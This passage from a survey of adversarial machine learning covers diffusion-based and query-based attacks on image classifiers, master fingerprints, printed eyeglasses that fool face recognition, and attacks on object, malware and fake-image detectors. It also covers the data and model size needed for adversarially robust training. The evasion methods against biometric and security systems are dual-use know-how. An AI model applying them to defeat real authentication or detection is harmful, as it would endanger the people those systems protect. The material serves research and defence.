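| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 92.4% | 12.3 and 16.2 |

The success rates count every image that the target did not assign to the requested class. They were not checked against human labels, so they include any images that really did show another class. An automatic estimate of the share of realistic images fell from 0.95 to 0.81 for the GAN under attack, but only from 0.94 to 0.90 for AdvDiff. This supports the claim that diffusion models handle the attack better, although an automatic estimate cannot replace human labels.

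DiffAttack, also from 2023, starts from an existing photograph. It runs the diffusion process partly backwards to find a noisy latent version, changes this to fool a surrogate classifier, and then denoises it. It also disrupts the diffusion model's attention, which links parts of the image to words in the prompt. The result is an edit of the photograph rather than a new image, but it can differ from the original by more than a pixel bound would allow.

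AdvDiff's images made against ResNet-50 fooled three other classifiers only 15% to 21% of the time, but they fooled a fourth, the transformer BEiT, 78.8% of the time. *NatADiff* (2025) was designed to make images that transfer better to other classifiers. It starts from pure noise, and its prompt names both the true class and the wrong one, which steers the image towards features that the two classes share. It also returns to noisier stages and denoises again, so that the model can repair flaws the attack introduced.

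### The comparisons of autumn 2026

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, compared DiffAttack and NatADiff with a new attack that questions the target directly. It needs the target's probabilities but not its parameters. Like DiffAttack, it turns a photograph into a partly noisy latent version, x. To estimate a gradient, it changes x by a small amount η in q random directions u₁ to u_q:

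ĝ = (1/q) · Σ [S(x + ηu_k) − S(x)]/η · u_k

S is the logarithm of the probability that the target assigns to the most likely wrong label. Directions that raise S a lot count most in the sum. The attack moves every entry of x a small step in the direction of the sign of ĝ, as the fast gradient sign method does with pixels. It then takes one denoising step and repeats.

The test used 1,000 photographs and 11 ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the average accuracy after each attack. APA-GC was the strongest of the attacks that relied on a surrogate.

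| Attack | Queries to the target per image | Accuracy that remained | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| NatADiff | 0 | 34.3% | 66.1 |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| New attack | up to 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| New attack | up to 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| New attack, steered towards the runner-up class | up to 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

The unaltered photographs already had an FID of 57.8, so the new attack without steering added less than two points. Steering guides the diffusion model slightly toward the class with the target's second-highest score. This strengthens the attack but can add visible features of that class, and the FID rises by almost eight points.

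The attacks with no queries had a harder task because they received no answers from the target. Their figures are also averages over many surrogates, including poorly matched ones, while a real attacker would choose the best match. The fairest conclusion is that a few hundred answers from the target help an attacker more than a surrogate's gradients do.

Chen and colleagues also adapted Latent-HSJA to a diffusion model and tested it on ResNet-50. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 37.9% after 360 queries, but surprisingly, accuracy was higher after 7,200 queries, at 45.2%. Further queries move the attack's images closer to the original photograph and up to the boundary between two labels. Rounding the pixel values to save an ordinary image file then pushes many of the images back across that boundary. The new attack reduced accuracy to 10.3% with 720 queries, but it had access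 to probabilities, not just labels.

The new attack also reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained classifiers from 83.2% to 9.6%. The drop is less impressive than it sounds, because all four were older networks trained on one-step attacks, a defence that gives little protection against stronger attacks.

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search through written instructions instead of latent vectors. Given a photograph, a language model proposes a new background, different weather, and another material or colour for the object. An image editor carries out each instruction, and the target model returns confidence scores for the edited image. The attack then refines the instructions that came closest to fooling the target and combines those that work better together.

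With at most 100 queries per image, the new attack fooled ResNet-50 on 94.1% of photographs, averaging 9.1 queries when it succeeded. It fooled Swin, a transformer, 89.3% of the time, with an average of 12.8 queries. On DeiT, another transformer, it succeeded 88.0% of the time. The strongest of four earlier query attacks reached 82.6% on ResNet-50 and 26.6% on DeiT, but the earlier attacks had much less freedom because they kept their pixel changes within a bound.

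The edited images transferred about as well as DiffAttack's in one test and worse in another. With Swin as the source model, their average success rate across 11 classifiers was 55.9%, compared with 58.5% for DiffAttack. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, their rate was 56.9%, compared with 76.3% for DiffAttack. The edits changed the images more than DiffAttack did in the first test (an FID of 60.6 versus 52.7) but less in the second (62.0 versus 71.8).

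This attack also raises the problem of who decides the true label, because a language model, not a person, checked that each edited photograph still showed the original object and looked plausible. The same model proposed the edits, so its blind spots could affect both stages. Human labels for a sample of the photographs, like those collected in 2018, would make the success rates much more convincing.

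### Whether these are just ordinary errors

The main objection to this research is that the images only expose ordinary mistakes. No classifier is perfect, and a generator can produce endless unfamiliar pictures, some of them badly drawn, so a search will eventually find one that the classifier gets wrong. On this view, the attacks provide little evidence about the weakness that bounded attacks reveal.

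*Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) tested five classifiers on each of three image tasks. Some had been trained to resist bounded attacks. A classifier's resistance to changes in latent space correlated with its accuracy on ordinary images, not with its resistance to bounded attacks. Zhao and colleagues had found the same link with accuracy. Song and colleagues attribute both kinds of adversarial example to covariate shift, meaning that the inputs come from a different distribution than the training data.

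The instruction-based attack supports the same conclusion. Song, Go and Jung took the instructions that had fooled Swin and applied them unchanged to 21,500 new photographs of the same classes. On average, 11 classifiers misclassified 43.4% of the edited photographs. Instructions from a simpler version of the attack, without the guided search, still produced an error rate of 31.1%. These figures include photographs that the classifiers would have misclassified without any editing, so much of the effect probably comes from ordinary difficulty with unusual scenes.

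A useful control would be the classifier's error rate on images generated without searching for errors. Buzhinsky and colleagues propose this measure and call the corresponding accuracy "latent generation accuracy". If the classifier already gets 10% of these images wrong, the generator causes much of the problem, whereas an error rate of only 0.1% would mean that the search causes most of it.

The claim that the images are flawed is weaker. In the 2018 experiments, a majority of people recognised the intended digit in most of them. Song and colleagues also tested other classifiers on the confirmed images that had fooled the network of Mądry and colleagues. An adversarially trained ResNet classified 93.7% correctly, and an ordinarily trained network with the same design as the attacked one classified 95.1% correctly. Badly drawn or ambiguous digits should have caused errors in these classifiers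 too, so most of the errors were specific to the attacked network.

The images do not have to be unusual, either. Using gradients in latent space, Buzhinsky and colleagues often found deceptive changes that were barely visible and smaller than those Zhao and colleagues had found by random search. Conventional robustness still had some effect, since deceiving classifiers trained to resist bounded attacks required more visible changes.

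Many unrestricted adversarial examples are therefore ordinary errors, but they can still do harm because an attacker can deliberately pick images the classifier gets wrong, which test accuracy does not account for. If a classifier gets one generated image in a thousand wrong, most users will never notice, but an attacker who generates images at random will find an error after about a thousand attempts.

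## Generated inputs against fingerprint, face, malware and fake-image classifiers

Most of the attacks described so far targeted research classifiers, which nobody profits from fooling. Attackers have more to gain from fooling systems that unlock phones, recognise faces or screen files, but these systems are also harder to attack. A deceptive input may have to work after being printed and photographed, or still run as a program, and the attacker seldom has the system's parameters.

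### Fingerprints that match many people

The fingerprint sensor on a phone is small, so it reads only part of a finger. Because people never put a finger down in exactly the same place, the phone stores several partial prints of each registered finger and unlocks if a new reading matches any of them. This helps an impostor, because a partial print is less distinctive than a whole fingerprint and each one stored adds another chance of an accidental match.

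The matcher, the program that compares fingerprints, has an adjustable false-match rate, the probability that it accepts two prints from different people as a match. If the rate is 0.1% and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match against 12 stored prints is 1 − 0.999¹², or about 1.2%. With three registered fingers, or 36 prints, it is about 3.5%.

In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) looked for generated fingerprints that would fool a matcher much more often than chance. They trained a GAN on real prints and searched its latent space for the print that matched the most people, guided only by the matcher's decisions. They assumed an attacker who can run a copy of the matcher and has a collection of strangers' prints, but has never seen the victim's.

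Their main data set had 12 partial prints for each of 720 people. They used the prints from half the people for the search and the other half for testing. The table shows the share of people that a single generated print matched. The last row gives the share that an ordinary print should match by chance, given 12 independent comparisons.

| Matcher | 0.01% false-match rate | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
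| VeriFinger, people used in the search | 6.9% | 29.4% | 89.4% |
| VeriFinger, new people | 1.1% | 22.5% | 76.7% |
| Bozorth3, new people | 0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Innovatrics, new people | 0.8% | 3.6% | 25.3% |
| Chance | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11.4% |

The middle column, 0.1%, is the most realistic. Bontrager and colleagues think a real system is unlikely to use a rate of 1%, and that 0.01% would inconvenience genuine users. At 0.1%, the print made for VeriFinger matched 22.5% of new people, about 19 times the chance level.

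The attack was much weaker on the two matchers not used in the search. Bontrager and colleagues describe their print as around 30 times better than an average fingerprint on Bozorth3, but they compare it with the false-match rate for a single comparison. If all 12 comparisons are counted, the print is only two to three times better on both matchers at the 0.1% and 1% settings. A second print, from a GAN trained on inked fingerprints, matched 23.1% of people on Bozorth3 at the 0.1% setting but only 0.8% on Innovatrics. An attacker who doesn't know which matcher a phone uses therefore can't predict how well a print will work.

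VeriFinger and Innovatrics are commercial products, but all the tests used stored images. The researchers did not make an artificial finger or try to unlock a phone.

### Eyeglasses that fool face recognition

Someone facing a security camera usually can't edit its pictures, but can change what it records. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, trained a generator to design patterns for eyeglass frames. The training resembled AdvGAN's, with real eyeglass designs as the discriminator's examples, but the generator also had to produce colours an ordinary printer could reproduce and patterns that worked from several angles.

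The attack assumed full access to the face recognition networks. The researchers had trained four of these themselves, two to recognise 10 people and two to recognise 143. Three of the researchers then wore the printed frames and moved their heads in front of a camera.

On average, the networks mistook the wearer of the deceptively patterned glasses for somebody else in 97% of video frames, and the lowest rate was 81%. Most of this effect came from the deceptive pattern, since ordinary generated glasses without it caused such mistakes only 3% to 22% of the time in digital tests, depending on the network.

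Impersonating a particular person was harder. The networks identified the wearer as the intended person in 68% of frames on average, but individual attempts ranged from 3% to 100%. When an impersonation failed, the researchers picked another target at random, so the average leaves out the failures. They went through 22 targets to get 12 results. In four of those 12, a system using the researchers' confidence threshold would have rejected the impostor in every frame.

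Under varied lighting, one researcher's glasses fooled the face-recognition networks in 88% of video frames when the generator had been trained to allow for changes in light, but in only 40% when it had not. Images that fooled one of the two network designs also fooled the other in 20% to 52% of cases.

The glasses were fairly inconspicuous. In an online study, 301 people judged from flat pictures of frames whether each pattern was real or made by an algorithm. They called 61% of the real patterns real, compared with 47% of the deceptive ones. Sharif and colleagues did not test a deployed face recognition system, so their results mainly show that a deceptive pattern can still work after being printed and filmed when the attacker knows the network.

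### Logos that a detector reports as traffic signs

An object detector looks for objects within a larger picture, so it can also report something that isn't there. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, made logos that detectors wrongly identified as traffic signs. People would see no traffic sign in such a logo, and it would not look suspicious on a van or billboard.

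The attacker, who had full access to the detector, searched the latent space of an existing logo GAN for logos that would fool it. The search penalized latent vectors unlike those used to train the GAN. Without this penalty, the logos looked artificial. The search succeeded in 67% of attempts against a detector based on ResNet-101, 76% against one based on Inception v2, and 5% against SSD Mobilenet, which is faster but less accurate. Logos made for one of the first two detectors fooled the other 51% to 64% of the time, but fooled SSD Mobilenet only 17% to 28% of the time.

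For a physical test, the researchers printed nine logos on ordinary paper, each 20 centimetres wide, and photographed them from six positions. Three logos targeted each detector, giving 18 photographs per detector. The ResNet-101 detector reported a sign of the intended type in 16 of its 18 photographs, and the Inception detector in all 18, always with at least 84% confidence. SSD Mobilenet did so in eight, sometimes with low confidence.

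Neither of the two ordinary logos used as controls set off any detector, but a larger control group would be needed to show how often harmless logos cause the same mistake. Kotuliak and colleagues tested published research models. They did not test a vehicle, which could compare successive camera images or check a map before reacting to a sign.

### Malware and the problem of working programs

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, trained a generator to disguise malicious programs from detectors they built themselves. They assumed that the attacker knew which program features a detector used and could see its classifications, but did not know its parameters. Detection rates fell from more than 90% to about 2% or less.

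However, the generator altered lists of 160 yes-or-no features, not the programs themselves. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain that there is usually no way to turn an altered list of features back into a program, whereas changing an image classifier's input changes the image itself. Editing a program to change one feature can also change others, and the edited program must still do its job, look plausible and survive any automatic clean-up before the detector examines it. A list that fools a detector may therefore not correspond to any working program.

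This weakens the evidence from Hu and Tan's study but does not rule out such attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues themselves made realistic Android apps that evaded a well-known research detector, and each app usually took minutes to make.

### Detectors of fake images

Image generators leave traces in their images that depend on how the generator works. Stable Diffusion, for example, makes a compressed version of a picture and then expands it, which leaves marks that a generator working directly on pixels does not leave. Some generators that assemble images from a fixed set of pieces leave faint grids.

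A fake-image detector can learn any pattern that separates the real images in its training data from the fakes. If all the fakes come from one generator, the easiest pattern to learn may be the trace that generator leaves in its images. Another generator's images lack that trace, so the detector may label them real, even though nobody has tried to evade detection.

Reconstruction-based detectors rely on a more general clue, which is that a generative model usually rebuilds generated images more accurately than photographs. They use the model to take an image apart and rebuild it, then measure how much the result differs from the original. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on images from four generators. DIRE was almost perfect on images from the generator used in its training, but much worse on those from unfamiliar designs such as FLUX. LaRE²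 generalized better because it works on compressed images. AEROBLADE was stable across generators because it does not train a classifier.

None of the detectors withstood a deliberate attack. Jiang and colleagues altered both real and generated images with a 100-step gradient attack that changed no pixel value by more than 8/255. When the attacker had full access to the detector, accuracy fell to nearly zero for every detection method and generator, so the detectors labelled almost every fake image as real and almost every photograph as fake.

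When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator used in training, the detectors' average accuracy was still only 49% to 52%. The detectors tended to put every image in the same class, which gives 50% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of real and fake images, so these figures don't mean that half of the fakes got through. A detector that labels every image "real" is useless and helps someone spreading fakes, because all of them get through. One that labels every image "fake" doesn't help them, but it is also useless because it rejects every genuine photograph.

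These detectors are fragile because the differences they measure are so small. Jiang and colleagues found that the attack changed DIRE's measurements by about 90% of their original size. Two standard defences gave little help:

- **Adversarial training.** DIRE's accuracy under attack stayed at zero for three generators and reached 3.4% for the fourth. LaRE² did better, with 23% to 39% for three generators and 90% for FLUX.
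- **Purification.** This method adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attack too. It also removed the traces that the detectors need, and their accuracy on unaltered images fell to between 51% and 63%.

Awad and colleagues found that attacks do not always transfer this well between detectors. Both studies used published research detectors, so their results may not apply to commercial services that combine several methods.

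### Use by real attackers

There is little evidence that criminals use adversarial examples. Giovanni Apruzzese, a security researcher, and his colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a company's working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) cites a study that found small traces of adversarial inputs to a working phishing detector, but none made with a published attack.

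*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors. But it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. Successful attacks may also go unnoticed, and an incident database contains only reported incidents.

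The usual explanation is that easier methods exist. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who wants to fool an image classifier can change the brightness or contrast, or try random images until one works. Against fake-image detectors such as DIRE, it may be enough to switch to a generator the detector has not seen.

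Nasr and colleagues also found a practical adversarial attack, which did not need a GAN. With Gmail's permission, they showed that fooling one neural network in its malware scanning could let malicious files through. Google has since deployed a more robust version. Gmail's scanner was a deployed system, unlike the targets in the studies of fingerprints, glasses, logos and fake images.

Copying a real fingerprint is simpler than generating one. According to Cisco Talos' *Phone, computer fingerprint scanners can be defeated with 3-D printing*, fake fingerprints got past the sensors at least once in about 80% of cases on average. CyberScoop reports that the copies unlocked eight models of devices, including phones, laptops and padlocks, but that Talos gave no examples of successful attacks outside its own tests. Unlike a copy, a generated master print doesn't require the victim's fingerprint,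 so it would be most useful to a thief with a stranger's phone, but it would first have to work on a physical sensor.

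## Why resisting adversarial inputs takes more data

Adversarial training works much better on the images a network has trained on than on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until it fully fitted the training images even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. The same kind of training on MNIST left only a small gap between training and test images, with about 90% accuracy under attack. The researchers suspected that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are plenty for ordinary accuracy but too few for robust accuracy.

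### Two noisy classes

Schmidt and colleagues studied this mathematically using a very simple kind of data. Each example is a list of d numbers from one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The first class is centred at θ, an unknown list of numbers with a typical size of 1, and the second at −θ. An example is its class's centre plus random noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

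A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results and uses the average as its weights. It labels a new input +1 if the weighted sum is positive.

Suppose d is 3,072 (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image), every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. A single value then has the right sign only 58% of the time, so it is almost useless. The table shows how well the learner does when an attacker may change each value by ε = 0.5.

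| | One training example | Ten training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in favour of the correct class | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Typical random variation in the score | 1,413 | 519 |
| Most that the attacker can subtract | 6,250 | 2,313 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Robust accuracy | 1% | 93% |

With one training example, each weight is a correct value of size 1 plus noise of about 5. The noise mostly cancels on an ordinary input, but it makes up most of the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum determines how far an attacker can shift the score. A robust classifier exists, but one example isn't enough to find it. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise. With unlimited examples, the weights would equal θ, the attacker could subtract only 1,536 from the score, and robust accuracy would be nearly 100%.

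In general, one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy if the noise stays within the limit. For robust accuracy, the averaging method needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, unless ε is very small. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method, however much computation it uses, can manage with many fewer. Their argument goes like this:

1. Choose θ at random and give the learner n examples.
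2. The learner's best estimate of θ is n/(σ² + n) times the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label. If the examples are few and noisy, every entry of this estimate is close to zero.
3. As far as the learner can tell, new +1 examples form a cloud around the estimate, and new −1 examples form a cloud of the same shape around its opposite.
4. If no entry of the estimate is larger than ε, an attacker can subtract the estimate from every +1 example and add it to every −1 example. The two clouds then coincide, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.
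5. The attacker loses this option only when n reaches roughly ε²σ²/log d. At the highest noise level allowed, σ² is proportional to √d.

The attacker needs only the training examples to find this change, not θ or the classifier's weights. The same change works against every classifier trained on those examples, so the attack transfers between classifiers even in this simple setting.

If we ignore the constants and the logarithm, a robust classifier for data of this size needs about √3,072 ≈ 55 times as many examples as an ordinary one. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor would be 388. These figures show how the gap grows but not how large it is, and in the worked example ten examples were already enough for 93%. With the constants from the proof, the guaranteed minimum at d = 3,072 is less than one example, so the theorem establishes a gap only for much larger d. Experiments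 are needed to measure the gap for real images.

### Data for which the gap disappears

Schmidt and colleagues also studied data that look more like MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Each number in an example is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern somewhat more than half the time. One example is again enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need roughly √d examples to be robust.

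This time the learner can remove the gap by thresholding each input before classifying it, replacing every positive number with +1 and every negative number with −1. An attacker with an ε of 0.9 can lower a +1 to 0.1 but cannot make it negative, so thresholding restores the original input exactly. One example is then enough for robust accuracy too.

Experiments on real images fit both models. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large portions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, the networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

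They then replaced the first layer of the MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. The network needed far fewer images to become robust, and with this change alone it nearly matched the best published results at ε = 0.1. The original network could have learned such a layer, so the designers' knowledge of the data took the place of training examples, as built-in symmetry did for molecules. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

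The amount of extra data needed for robustness therefore depends on more than the number of values per image. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers and found that robustness is easier to learn when the classes are far apart and the examples within each class are close together, and harder when some labels are wrong. They caution that most of the theory uses simple artificial data and most of the experiments use only images.

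### Extra images without labels

A developer who needs more data may not need more labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, start from the observation that a robust classifier has to give the same answer for an image and for slightly altered versions of it. Checking this doesn't require knowing the right answer. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

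1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new classifier on all the images with a form of adversarial training.

For the two Gaussian classes, they proved that this needs only as many labels as ordinary accuracy does. The additional examples can all be unlabelled, although their proof guarantees success only with 72 times as many of them as it would require if they were labelled. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, but as long as clearly more than half are right, their average still points towards θ, and the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows.

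For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They used a classifier to pick pictures that seemed to belong to the ten classes. They also removed the labels from 531,000 of SVHN's images. The first row of the table shows an earlier network that used the same kind of adversarial training.

| Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
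|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 labelled | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, with 500,000 pseudo-labelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| The same 550,000, without adversarial training | 96.4% | 0% |
| SVHN, 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| SVHN, with 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| SVHN, all 604,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

ε was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for SVHN. On SVHN, the true labels added only 0.4 points, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images themselves. On CIFAR-10, 8,000 labels together with the unlabelled pictures were enough to beat adversarial training on all 50,000 labelled images. The method also improved a certified defence, raising the share of CIFAR-10 images with a guaranteed correct answer at ε = 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%.

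The returns diminished, however, with the first 100,000 unlabelled images giving about half the gain of all 500,000. Standard ways of altering existing images to create more training data, such as covering part of an image, added essentially nothing to robust accuracy.

Three other groups studied the same idea at the time. Uesato and colleagues also added Tiny Images to CIFAR-10 and got comparable results. The groups led by Najafi and Zhai removed labels from existing datasets instead of adding new images.

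### More parameters as well as more data

A robust classifier may also have to be larger. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the maximum rate at which a function's output can change with its input. If a classifier gives an image a score of 1 and changes its answer at 0, an attacker has to move the image at least 1/L to change the answer, so a small L guarantees some robustness.

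Fitting n examples generally takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes many more. For a network with N parameters and inputs with d values, constants and logarithms aside,

L ≥ √(nd/N)

A network with 50,000 parameters would have an L of at least about 55 on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Getting L down to about 1 would take nd parameters, or 154 million.

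The proof uses isoperimetry, the property that in many dimensions a smooth function has nearly the same output almost everywhere. A given smooth function is therefore very unlikely to match n noisy labels by chance, with a probability of at most roughly e^(−nd/L²). A network with N parameters can represent only about e^N noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, N must be at least about nd/L².

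This many parameters can also be enough. A function can store all n examples with their labels, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump around each example.

The law has three main assumptions:

- The parameters are not enormous, and the network's output changes smoothly with them.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube do, and so do mixtures of such groups, but it is unclear how well photographs fit.
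- The labels contain some noise, and the network fits them more closely than that noise should allow. A developer who stops training before this point may avoid the law's conclusion.

The second assumption matters a great deal. For arbitrary bounded data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves only L ≥ √(n/N), without the factor d. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the full law for a broader family of distributions than the original, under an additional condition on the network.

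Bubeck and Sellke also applied the law to real data, an exercise they call highly speculative. The pixel count overstates how freely real images vary, so they replaced d with a guess at the effective dimension. For MNIST, they estimated 1 million to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, the estimate was 10 billion to 100 billion, about a hundred times the size of the robust networks of the time.

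The law covers how well a network fits its training examples, not its robust accuracy on new ones. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two for arbitrary data, but its general result uses a much weaker bound that grows as n^(1/d), which is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10. The law also does not guarantee that a large network will be robust.

If the law applies to real images, more data alone can make a smooth fit harder. Ten times as many examples would raise the minimum L by a factor of about 3.2 unless the network also grew. A developer who follows Schmidt and colleagues' advice to collect more data would then also need more parameters and more computation to train them.

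### When robustness needs no extra data

A recent theorem seems to contradict the Gaussian result. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) presents a similar result.

The two theorems are compatible because Schmidt and colleagues studied particular distributions, whereas Hanneke and Shaeiri asked how many examples are enough for every possible distribution. In the worst case, even ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a family of classifiers can produce. For linear classifiers, the VC dimension is about d, or roughly 3,000 for CIFAR-10 images. The two Gaussian classes are an unusually easy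 case in which ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √d, which is still fewer than d.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's method trains robust classifiers on random subsets, each containing about half the examples, and takes a majority vote. The vote is essential because earlier work found that a single classifier chosen to resist attacks on the training examples, which is the goal of adversarial training, can in some cases fail no matter how many examples it gets. Part of adversarial training's apparent need for data may therefore come from a poor learning method. But the exact version in the proof averages over every possible subset, which is not feasible for real data, and Hanneke and Shaeiri leave a practical version to future work.

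Training can also take less data if the model doesn't have to resist every perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which resisting nearly all perturbations takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while resisting all of them takes more. This weaker protection is useful against accidental changes, but an attacker will look for the few perturbations that still work.

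### When more data hurts

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, showed that additional data can make an adversarially trained classifier worse. They used two Gaussian classes and a simple linear loss, and found three patterns:

- If ε is small compared with the class means, more data always helps.
- If ε is slightly below the class means, the loss falls, rises for a while and then falls again.
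- If ε is at least as large as the class means, the loss eventually rises with every added example.

The last pattern comes from errors in estimating the class means. If an attacker can move a value by more than its class mean, the attacker can reverse what that value indicates, so adversarial training should give it a weight of zero. With few examples, chance makes some means look larger than they are, and the classifier keeps weights that happen to help on ordinary inputs. More data corrects the estimates and removes those weights, which makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

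However, Min and colleagues measured the loss on unaltered inputs, not robust accuracy. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) used the same measure to show that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers. Both papers therefore show that making a classifier robust can reduce its ordinary accuracy by a larger amount as data grows, but not that more data makes a classifier easier to attack.

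*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shows, though only for a simple linear model, that adding more hard examples to adversarial training raises ordinary accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. The choice of examples can therefore matter as much as their number.

Without adversarial training, larger image datasets have improved robustness only slightly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as many training images lowered the attacks' success rate by only 3.2 percentage points on average, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so part of the 3.2-point gain may come from their size. The attacks visibly changed the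 images, for example by overlaying geometric patterns, so these figures may not apply to small perturbations.

### Cause or obstacle

In the Gaussian model, the vulnerability comes entirely from having too little data. The averaging method becomes robust once it has enough examples, even though it never trains on attacked inputs. This is because the attacker exploits noise in the weights, which averages out as examples are added.

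Real image classifiers do not behave this way. Carmon and colleagues trained a network on 550,000 images without adversarial training, and it had excellent ordinary accuracy but no robust accuracy. The non-robust patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied may explain this result. Such patterns remain useful for classifying images however many are added, so ordinary training keeps relying on them. Lack of data is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of adversarial examples in real networks.

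A shortage of data is an obstacle to making networks resist adversarial inputs. A network trained to resist attacks can do so on nearly all its training images and still fail on about half of new ones. Extra images reduce these failures but do not eliminate them. With 11 times as many images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 7.1 points, but ordinary accuracy rose too, so the gap between the two shrank only from 29.5 points to 27.2. On SVHN, with about eight times as many images, the gap shrank from 19.4 points to 11.1.

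## What adversarial training costs and how far it gets

Extra images make a network much more robust only if the developer trains it on adversarially altered versions of them, and producing those versions takes most of the computation.

### Attack first, then correct

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after an attacker has changed each image in the most harmful way the bound allows:

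min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change. The maximum is the attacker's problem, and the minimum is the developer's. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. A training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images and attack each one, usually in ten steps, using the network's current parameters.
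2. Calculate the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss.
4. Discard the attacked images. The network has changed, so even the same images will need a new attack next time.

The four-pixel classifier started with weights of 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and its image had pixels of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the worst change lowers the three pixels with positive weights and raises the other one, which gives 0.8, 0.9, 0.0 and 0.1. The probability of "bright top" falls from 0.495 to 0.478. Updating the weights on this attacked image gives 0.52, 0.27, 0.30 and 0.15, whereas ordinary training gave 0.55, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.20. The third weight stays at 0.30 because the attack reduces that pixel to zero.

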